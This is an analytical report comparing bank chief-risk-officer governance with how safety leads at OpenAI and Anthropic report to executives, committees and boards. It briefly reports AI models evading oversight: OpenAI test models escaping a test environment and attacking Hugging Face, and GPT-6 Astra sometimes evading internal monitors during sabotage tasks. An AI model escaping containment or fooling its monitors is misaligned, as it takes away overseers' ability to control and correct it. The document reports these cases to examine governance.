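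The vacancy probably didn't sink the bank by itself. By the end of 2021, when Izurieta was still CRO, SVB had already bought most of the bonds that later caused its losses. A CRO might have pressed for more protection against rising rates during 2022, but no one can know whether the CEO or the directors would have listened. The case is better evidence about enforcement, because a large bank company left a legally required post empty for eight months and supervisors responded mainly with a series of findings about its governance in general.

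### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Barr partly blamed a shift in policy in the years before the failure. Supervisors told the review that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Since 2025, bank regulators have again been trying to reduce that burden.

The OCC proposed raising the threshold for its heightened standards guidelines from $50 billion to $700 billion in a notice published on 30 December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The number of banks covered would fall from 38 to eight, and the number of banking groups from 31 to five. The OCC argued that the guidelines were so prescriptive that only the largest and most complex banks could justify the burden. It said directors of the banks no longer covered would have more time for strategy and for their banks' most important risks. The OCC could still apply the guidelines to a smaller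 bank that was highly complex or unusually risky, but it repeated an earlier statement that it would do so only in extraordinary circumstances.

The OCC noted that other rules, including section 252.33 of Regulation YY, already encourage good governance. That is a fair point about risk committees and reporting lines, which both sets of rules cover, but not about dismissal. The 30 banks that left the scheme would no longer need their directors' approval to remove a chief risk executive, and Regulation YY has no equivalent requirement. Many would probably keep the practice, having had years to write it into their committee charters, but a board could drop it whenever a CEO found it inconvenient.

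The OCC also asked whether it should scrap the guidelines. According to Banking Dive, most bank trade groups want it to do so, or at least to replace them with non-binding guidance. The Financial Services Forum (2026), which represents the eight largest US banks, called for full rescission, arguing that the guidelines impose a single approach on every bank and that no statute requires them. Raising the threshold to $700 billion would do little for its biggest members, because the guidelines would still cover them. Repeal is a realistic prospect, since in April the OCC (2026) rescinded separate guidelines on how large banks should plan to recover from a crisis.

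The opponents include some bankers. ICBA, the trade association for small community banks, supported reducing unnecessary burdens in its *Letter to the OCC Regarding Its Proposal to Modify the Threshold* (2026), but argued that a $700 billion threshold went far beyond what was safe, given recent supervisory experience. Its members compete with the banks that would gain the exemption, so it isn't neutral either. A much harsher letter of 7 May, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), accused the OCC of doing the bidding of big banks and warned of larger executive bonuses followed by failures and bailouts.

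According to *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026), the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) finalised standards on 27 August that direct examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. A vacant chief risk officer post is a governance weakness that may cause no financial loss for years, so examiners following these standards may hesitate to press a bank about it.

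The OCC has a serious answer to this worry, and SVB provides some evidence for it. The OCC's proposal cites Jeremy Newell's testimony to Congress after the 2023 bank failures, in which he argued that supervisors had become preoccupied with banks' processes and governance at the expense of their financial condition. At SVB, supervisors issued their findings on governance in May 2022 and their finding on interest-rate risk only in November. But a bank with a strong CRO shouldn't need an examiner to point out its interest-rate risk, so supervisors have reason to care about governance as well as financial condition.

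The older rules remain in force for now. The Federal Reserve's (2026) latest amendments to Regulation YY, which took effect on 2 November, concern stress tests, not CROs. The guidelines still had the $50 billion threshold in late August, and the OCC (2026) had listed no final version of its proposal among its bulletins by 2 December. Until it issues one, a national bank of that size should still get its directors' approval before removing a chief risk executive.

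## To whom do OpenAI's safety leads answer?

OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, works under an executive who also runs research. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he chooses makes the final decision on releasing a model. A committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can overrule them and halt a release, but no public rule gives Jain the right to take a warning to that committee herself.

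### The chain of command since July 2026

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who took the new role of vice president of research and safety. Chen said the change was meant to give safety staff an earlier say in decisions about models. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, which relied on reporting by Wired, adds that Jain became interim head of safety systems when Johannes Heidecke left the post.

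Jain's job also covers preparedness, OpenAI's name for assessing whether a model could cause severe harm. Dylan Scandinaro ran a separate preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in other teams. OpenAI disputed this on 18 August. A spokesperson told The Next Web that the team still existed, and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety" (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

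In both accounts, different people now handle different risks. The accounts differ mainly on whether those people are still a team. Scandinaro has moved to a narrower job, studying the implications of AI that improves itself. Jain therefore seems to be the most junior person responsible for all three subjects, which makes her OpenAI's safety lead and its nearest equivalent to a bank's CRO. The spokesperson left out the word "interim", so it is unclear whether Jain now has the job permanently.

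| Who reports to whom | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks → Jain | OpenAI's statement to The Next Web, 18 August 2026 | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| Jain → Glaese | Chen's July 2026 memo, as The Next Web described it | Reported |
| Glaese → Chen | Chen leads research and announced her new role | Inferred |
| Chen → Altman | Chen's rank as chief research officer | Inferred |

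If both inferences are right, Jain is three levels below Altman, and both people in between are responsible for delivering research. Suppose the leader for biological risk thinks a model needs another month of testing. The request would go to Jain, then Glaese, then Chen, and either of the last two might reasonably ask whether two weeks would be enough. The request could be much milder by the time it reached Altman. OpenAI's formal process for approving models gives safety staff another route to the top, although Altman controls who sits on the committee that runs it.

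### Who decides under the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) contains the decision rules. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tests models for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each. A model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, for example, reaches the "High" threshold, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model that creates a new kind of threat reaches "Critical" and needs safeguards even during development.

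Staff put the test results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. The SAG decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper tests, which may involve outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also reviews a Safeguards Report, which covers how the model could cause severe harm, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. The SAG can then recommend release, request more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. OpenAI asks the SAG to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

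The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the CEO or a person the CEO designates. Leadership can accept or reject it, and decides how much remaining risk OpenAI will take. It can also decide without the SAG's participation. OpenAI says the SAG does not have the ability to "filibuster", meaning to hold up a decision by prolonging debate. OpenAI presumably wanted to prevent a slow or divided committee from accidentally gaining a veto, but the rule also lets leadership bypass a committee that is slow because the evidence is worrying.

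Leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them. OpenAI says this brings in fresh perspectives while keeping some experience. That is sensible, but a member who wants a second term needs to be reappointed by the people whose plans the SAG reviews. The chair makes any final decision the SAG needs, so whether leadership picks a cautious or an impatient chair could matter more than its choice of the other members.

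Altman can designate someone else to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and nothing in the framework stops him from choosing Chen or Glaese. The executive responsible for building the model would then also make that decision. OpenAI has not published the name of any designated person.

The SAG makes a few decisions itself. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG decides. This matters because a model outside the framework needs neither report. The SAG also approves the "threat models", the accounts of how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information, so a CEO who rejected the SAG's advice would have trouble hiding that from the staff. The public learns less, since OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for a major release but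 not the SAG's recommendation.

Leadership also has the final say on changes to the framework, though the SAG reviews them first. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must stay more protective than the rival. All of these conditions involve judgement, and leadership would decide whether they are met.

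OpenAI has since published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements, but says it still uses the Preparedness Framework to manage the most serious risks.

### How Astra got from test results to release

GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was OpenAI's first model to reach a Critical threshold. One way for a model to reach that threshold in cybersecurity is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On the night of 6 August, after several days of testing, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

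The early evidence needed interpreting. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have learned about some of those flaws in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra also did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a second version of the test that used 20 recently disclosed flaws. OpenAI's experts then watched Astra attack a web browser and an operating system without suggesting how to do it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, so they had Astra attack the official release, which it broke into after another 12 hours.

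Irregular, an outside security firm, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in one of Irregular's test suites, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but made no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used that finding as an excuse to avoid the Critical label, but it applied the label on 1 September, which counts in favour of whoever made the decision.

Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development in this situation until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. But the framework contains no such standard, because OpenAI expected to write one before any model reached that level. On 7 August OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It could argue that it had now specified the controls, so work that complied with them could continue. Not For Private Gain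 (2026), a group that opposed OpenAI's corporate restructuring, objected that the company was improvising protections it should have had ready. The group has a point, because outsiders had no published standard to check the new controls against.

On 18 August, OpenAI set out further changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It was concerned by the evidence about Astra and by a July incident in which other OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI would rewrite the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version yet, so the April 2025 text remains the best guide to its decision rules.

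On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, which it had held back while it raised its security requirements. On 1 September, it labelled Astra Critical and, in the same post, judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, at first to a limited set of organisations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* said paying users would get it over the following days. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cybersecurity features.

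OpenAI says in the system card that an internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. The group and leadership probably agreed. OpenAI does not name the group's members or the person who decided for leadership.

OpenAI's leadership accepted at least one known risk when it released Astra. *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told it to evade the company's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also noted that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. Releasing it may have been the right decision, but a research executive could have made that decision alone if Altman had delegated it.

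Smith (2026) reported in late September, in *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch*, that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI takes some warnings seriously, but weaker evidence that its safety leads are independent, because a CEO who agrees with their warning will act on it whoever they report to.

### The committee that can halt a release

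The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is supposed to provide a check when the CEO doesn't agree. It was much weaker when the board created it in May 2024, because Altman was one of the four directors who led it and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left the committee that September. Fortune (2024) reported that Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, would become its chair, and that it would gain the power to delay launches until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's safety concerns.

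The committee's power now rests partly on agreements with two states. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. As Not For Private Gain describes them, the SSC is a committee of the nonprofit's board that oversees safety and security in developing and deploying models, and it can require safeguards or halt a release. When the company's own directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not the shareholders' financial interests.

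These terms go further than the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI has not updated to reflect them. Under the April 2025 text, the SSC has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports, while the board has the power to reverse decisions. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview published by Fortune (2025), that the committee dealt with the whole range of safety and security issues raised by widely used AI systems, not just threats to humanity's existence.

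Exactly what the committee can block is still unclear, because OpenAI has not published the board resolution that sets out the committee's authority or explained what it counts as a safety and security issue. Releasing a model that can write cyberattacks surely counts, but OpenAI might call cutting the number of people who test models for that ability an ordinary budget decision.

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power is Kolter's testimony at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Kolter said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which had also delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

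Kolter's mention of a "final review" suggests that the SSC examines at least some models before release, which the published framework doesn't require. But he was describing his own committee, in a case OpenAI was defending, and he didn't say in his testimony which models the committee delayed, or why. OpenAI's executives may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it asked only for delays they could easily accept.

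It is also unclear what the SSC did about Astra. CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the SSC has the final say over new releases, including Astra. But OpenAI's announcements of 7 August, 1 September and 3 September do not mention the SSC. The outlet also noted that Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's security incidents, and that OpenAI had not answered questions about his views.

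### Part-time members and shared directors

Not For Private Gain doubts that the SSC has the capacity to do its job. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to work on grants. The agreements with the attorneys general require the company to provide the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, raised the same issue a year earlier, when he told the Associated Press, in the interview Fortune carried, that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

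Staff matter because a Safeguards Report for a model like Astra is highly technical. A director with another job and a week to read it can ask good questions but can't rerun the tests. Without its own staff, the committee has to rely on the people whose work it is reviewing. Outside assessors might help. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, including the model evaluator METR, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They would be much more useful to the SSC if they could report to it directly.

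The group's other complaint was that the nonprofit and the company had almost the same directors. When it wrote, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's. Bret Taylor chairs both. Two newer directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run businesses that are large enough customers of OpenAI to appear on its website. A director might approve the company's sales targets and then, on the same day, decide whether to postpone the model needed to meet them. The rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions reduces this conflict on paper, and shared directors hear about launches early. But it is hard for directors to disregard sales targets they have just approved.

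OpenAI has responded to part of this criticism. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, to its board and to the SSC. He attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. His appointment seems to satisfy the agreements' requirement that, within a year of the restructuring, at least one director besides Kolter should sit only on the nonprofit's board. The Foundation says the SSC governs safety and security practices across OpenAI, and that its governance is stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions.

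In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked the world to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. His technical knowledge should make the committee harder to mislead, but he is another part-time member and still advises the US government's centre for testing AI models.

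The power to halt a release would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because the models were still in testing. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that they did not need to stop it. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. Nobody outside the company knows whether the SSC had heard about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation, which is appropriate, but a committee that had heard about the signs in June might have stopped the test.

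### How Jain's post does on five tests

**Reporting line.** Jain clearly fails this test, because Jain reports to Glaese, not to the board or to Altman. The SAG gives safety staff a second route to Altman, since its recommendations go to him or his delegate. It may even include Jain, because OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes it as a team of internal safety leaders. But the SAG also reports to management.

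**Private meetings with directors.** OpenAI has published no rule that gives Jain, the SAG's chair or any other safety lead a direct line to the SSC. Under the Preparedness Framework, the reports and information the SSC can demand come from OpenAI Leadership, and nobody is required to tell the SSC when leadership rejects the SAG's advice. A separate policy lets employees report suspected violations, but it is less useful if Jain thinks a lawful and properly approved release is a mistake.

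Jain may well have private contact with Kolter. His committee asks for data, which she quite possibly supplies, and he could also telephone her whenever he likes. But if an executive wanted to stop this informal contact, Jain would have no written right to rely on.

*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter by the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni, addresses the SSC, the SAG and a body called the Mission Advisory Council as the holders of "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". The researchers clearly thought the SSC was worth writing to, but OpenAI had fired them the week before, so their letter doesn't show that current staff can raise a concern with the committee privately.

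Glaese is not independent of the work she judges, because her title covers both research and safety. She answers for a model's delays as well as its safety. Jain has a milder version of the same problem. The Next Web reports that Heidecke's job covered both training models to behave well and testing them for dangerous abilities. If Jain inherited all of it, her staff help to build the safeguards and supply the evidence that they work. The SAG could provide a second opinion, but outsiders can't tell how independent it is without knowing who its members are.

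There is no public rule on who sets Jain's pay or what it is based on. The framework makes the CEO or his delegate responsible for resourcing safety work and does not require directors to approve the amount. Leadership has been willing to spend heavily, at least after a crisis. Constantin reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face attack adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A safety lead would have little protection if leadership later decided to cut that to 5%.

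**Stopping a decision.** Neither Jain nor the SAG can veto a release. The SSC can, so OpenAI has a body outside management with that power, which Ana's lab lacked in the earlier hypothetical. But a disagreement may not reach the committee in time. Suppose that on Monday the SAG recommends delaying a release by a month. On Tuesday, Altman's delegate rejects the advice and schedules the launch for Thursday. If the SSC reviews every major model before release, as Kolter's testimony suggests, its members will have until Thursday to ask what the SAG thought. If it reviews only the releases that management brings to it, they may learn about the disagreement from an employee or the news.

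## To whom does Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer answer?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, jointly decide whether the risks of the company's models are acceptable. The board of directors usually hears about the decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees who can elect most of the directors. The RSO still appears to be Jared Kaplan, who is also Anthropic's chief science officer and one of its seven founders. Kaplan has far more power than Saachi Jain at OpenAI, but he has a second job that bank regulators would not let a CRO hold.

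### Six duties and a second job

The RSO is responsible for carrying out Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP; 2026). Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

The RSO has six main duties. The most powerful is approving "relevant" decisions to develop or release models, based on the company's risk assessments. The RSO also checks major contracts against the policy, oversees its implementation and the resources for it, handles reports of violations, decides what it means in unclear cases, and proposes changes to it.

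Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can propose a rule, interpret it, approve a model under it and then receive the complaint that the approval broke it. A large bank would split these duties among its risk function, compliance staff and internal auditors. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and about once a year Anthropic pays a third party to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That review doesn't cover the quality of the decisions, so it wouldn't report a problem if the officer followed every step but approved a dangerous model.

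The power to interpret the policy has mattered more since February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed the company to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic now recommends protections for the whole industry but doesn't promise to adopt all of them on its own. It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

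That may well be true, but it leaves the RSO with fewer fixed rules to rely on. Under the old policy, an RSO could refuse a release by pointing to a missing safeguard, much as a CRO points to a breached limit. Now the RSO more often has to argue that the overall case for safety is too weak. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay are conditional. One applies if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors with a model that could, for example, replace its entire research staff. Anthropic would then wait until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe.

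Kaplan became RSO in October 2024, succeeding Sam McCandlish, another founder. Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced a change since, although the RSP doesn't name the holder. As chief science officer, Kaplan is partly responsible for the research that produces new models, so he is judging work in which he has a professional interest. This is dual hatting, which the Basel Committee excuses only when it is unavoidable. Anthropic could easily afford two people. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share prospectus, puts its funds on hand at $131 billion.

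When Kaplan became Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), Anthropic also said it was hiring a head of responsible scaling to coordinate the daily work. A full-time deputy with no research to defend could make the analysis more objective, but the RSO still gives final approval.

### How Anthropic approves a Risk Report

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its released models and on any internal models that add significantly to certain risks. Its own experts assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues then criticise the draft, looking for weak methods and missing evidence, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The report and the comments go to Amodei and the RSO, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it can go ahead. They must then "promptly" send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and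 the trust.

Sending the comments is a valuable protection. Suppose a biologist at Anthropic thinks the tests underestimate how much a model helps someone grow a virus. Amodei and Kaplan might disagree and approve the report, but the directors and trustees would still receive her criticism. At OpenAI, nobody has to tell the Safety and Security Committee when leadership rejects the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

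Many employees can also check the result. Anthropic gives at least 200 of them the full report and the rest of its regular-clearance staff a version with minimal redactions. Until July, all regular-clearance staff were entitled to the full text. The company narrowed access because it was growing and some of the material was highly sensitive.

The latest edition we found of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Claude may have found real mistakes, but it isn't an outside reviewer. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its assessment of two of the four risks it tracks, though neither is above "low".

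One of those two concerned known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised it after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but until someone noticed it, even a fully independent RSO would have judged that risk on wrong information.

Timing is a more basic weakness. Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each release, so a model released in September might first appear in a report in December. If the model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, the company must publish a separate analysis of its risks, but the RSP doesn't require anyone to send that analysis to the board or the trust before the release. The trustees may hear about the model in their regular briefings, but the RSO's approval is the only one the policy clearly requires in advance.

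### When rivals' models become the argument

The board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what Anthropic calls "marginal risk analysis". This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger because other companies' models would be dangerous anyway.

For example, tests might show that a new model could help a small team produce a known pathogen, and that Anthropic's filters don't reliably prevent this. Amodei might reply that two competitors already sell models with the same ability and weaker filters, so holding this one back would protect almost nobody. He could be right, but each of the three companies could make the same argument about the other two, and all three models would stay on sale. Both executives also have a commercial reason to find the argument convincing, so it makes sense to ask other people to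 approve it.

The approval rule goes further than OpenAI's framework, which lets the company's leadership decide whether a rival's conduct justifies lowering its own requirements. When Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies even partly on a comparison with rivals, it must also explain in the report how its models and protections compare with theirs, what benefits would come from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

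However, the board and the trust get a vote only if the comparison plays "a major role" in the decision. The RSP doesn't name anyone to decide whether it does. Since the RSO makes judgement calls about what the policy means, Kaplan might decide whether his own decision needs approval. He and Amodei could honestly believe that their main reason for going ahead was the quality of the filters, with the comparison as a supporting point. The report would then explain the comparison, but the directors and trustees would have no vote on it.

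The rule also has the timing problem described above, because the board and the trust approve the Risk Report, but Anthropic can release a model between reports. Anthropic could fix this by requiring their approval before any release that relies heavily on the comparison. The exception probably hasn't applied yet, as Anthropic rated each of the four risks no higher than low in August.

### How a complaint reaches the board

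Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of the RSP, anonymously or by name, to several recipients, including the RSO and at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct confirmed breaches, keep a record and protect the person who made the report from retaliation. In March 2026, it posted a revised reporting policy that added channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation (Anthropic, 2026). Being able to ask informally should help employees who are worried but not sure enough to accuse anyone.

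Suppose an engineer finds that monitoring described in the last Risk Report has been switched off for a month. Anthropic can change its protections between Risk Reports, but it must keep track of noteworthy changes, and nobody recorded this one. The engineer can tell Kaplan, or the other executive if she thinks Kaplan ordered the change. The board gets a quarterly update on concerns like hers, including unfounded ones. If investigators confirm her concern and find a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly. It can choose whether to tell the public too.

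Including the unfounded reports is a good idea. If management rejected six complaints about the same team in one quarter, the directors would at least know to ask why.

When a complaint concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The RSP doesn't require that member to be independent of management. Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, both sit on the board and founded the company with Kaplan. Either would meet the requirement, though an outside director would be a much better choice.

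These procedures cover only breaches of the policy, so an employee who thinks Kaplan followed the rules but made the wrong decision has nothing to report. She can criticise the next Risk Report when Anthropic asks for internal comments. She can also speak publicly, since the company promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage anyone from raising safety concerns.

### The trust and the founders' share

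Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus of 26 October, describes the unusual structure of the board that receives these reports. The company's shares began trading on 19 November. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counted five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale.

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
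|---|---|---|
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F (a single share) | A company whose first members are the seven founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
| A | Public investors and other shareholders | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it |

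*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the trust fills four of the board's seven seats and the founders control the vote for the other three. Even if every other shareholder opposed the founders' candidates, the founders would win by 50.1% to 49.9%. Kaplan is one of the founders, so Anthropic's safety lead has a say in choosing some of the directors who oversee him, an influence a bank CRO would not normally have.

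The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. When Ben Bernanke joined them in July 2026, Anthropic described their role as appointing directors and advising the board and management on critical decisions. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, and in that period it proposed the first version of the rules that now require large bank holding companies to have a CRO who reports to directors. He is probably the trustee most likely to ask why the RSO has no similar reporting line.

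Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. One of the newest is Christopher Stubbs, a physicist at Harvard. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reported that, as a Harvard AI adviser, he had helped arrange the university's access to Claude. He therefore already knew Anthropic as a supplier, though this isn't a financial interest. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders had helped select the first trustees. He called the reliance on a few trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

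Mowshowitz also doubts the trust because he thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its choice of directors partly supports his view. When the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, Anthropic emphasised his experience of bringing more than 35 new medicines through development and approval. That experience is more useful for deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell than for working out whether a test for misalignment measured the right thing.

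The trust's majority has also been weaker in practice than on paper. The business ethics scholar Ewan Kingston quotes Anthropic's announcement that Narasimhan's appointment in April had given directors chosen by the trust a majority. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and Amodei could break a tie under the charter then in force.

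Other limits remain after the listing. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, writes that one seat in the trust's majority needs additional approvals. The trust can therefore fill only three of the seven seats on its own. Public investors can't easily enforce the trust agreement, because an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a full year before suing and keep that stake until the case ends. The trustees, the company and the founders' vehicle can each enforce it separately.

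Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. Employees might side with the trustees in a dispute over safety, but they would also own shares that could lose value if the company delayed an important model.

The trust has more direct ways to influence safety decisions than electing directors. Since April 2026 it has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. The normal timetable allows a week to send them the report and 30 days for their comments. Requesting a review doesn't suspend the release, so a model that Amodei and Kaplan had already approved could be in use throughout those five weeks.

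According to Sharma, the board's safety and risk committee helps oversee the safety and security of models. It might play the same role as a bank's risk committee, depending largely on who chairs it and whether it can stop anything. Daniela Amodei chairs the full board. Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it can opt out of some of the independent-director requirements that apply to other listed companies.

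Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its public purpose. A director could therefore properly count a missed revenue target as one reason to release a model. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security.

### Reporting line, meetings, pay and veto

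The RSO fails the test on reporting lines, at least on paper. The RSP doesn't specify whom the RSO reports to, and a chief science officer would normally report to the CEO. Amodei and the RSO jointly submit Risk Reports to the board and the trust, after the two have agreed. A CRO at a large bank reports directly to a committee of directors.

The RSP also doesn't give the RSO a right to meet directors without other executives present. This matters more at Anthropic than at many companies because any full board meeting includes Amodei and his sister unless they leave the room. Kaplan surely knows the directors well enough to arrange a private conversation, but the quarterly updates and trust briefings don't guarantee one, and the RSP doesn't specify who should give them.

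The RSO has more say over budget than Jain. Overseeing the policy includes the "allocation of sufficient resources", so Kaplan has written grounds to object if someone cuts the testing team. At OpenAI, the CEO or a delegate is responsible for resourcing. The RSP has no rule on the RSO's pay, however. Because Kaplan is a founder, his salary probably matters much less than his shares, which a good quarter for Anthropic could make more valuable whether or not its latest model is safe.

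The RSO's strongest protection is the power to refuse approval. Risk Reports go to Amodei and the RSO for "final review and approval", which most naturally means that both must agree. If so, Kaplan can block a report's approval by withholding his own, a power that neither Jain nor OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has. The Basel Committee leaves each bank to decide whether its chief risk officer has a similar power.

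The RSP contains no procedure for resolving a disagreement between Amodei and Kaplan. They might ask the board to settle it, or one might persuade the other. Sharma wants companies to decide in advance who can impose a pause and who can override it, and to record the reasons for any override before a release. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board on such questions. If Amodei released a model over Kaplan's refusal, Kaplan could call the release a breach of the policy, but the board would then have to rule on a model already in use.

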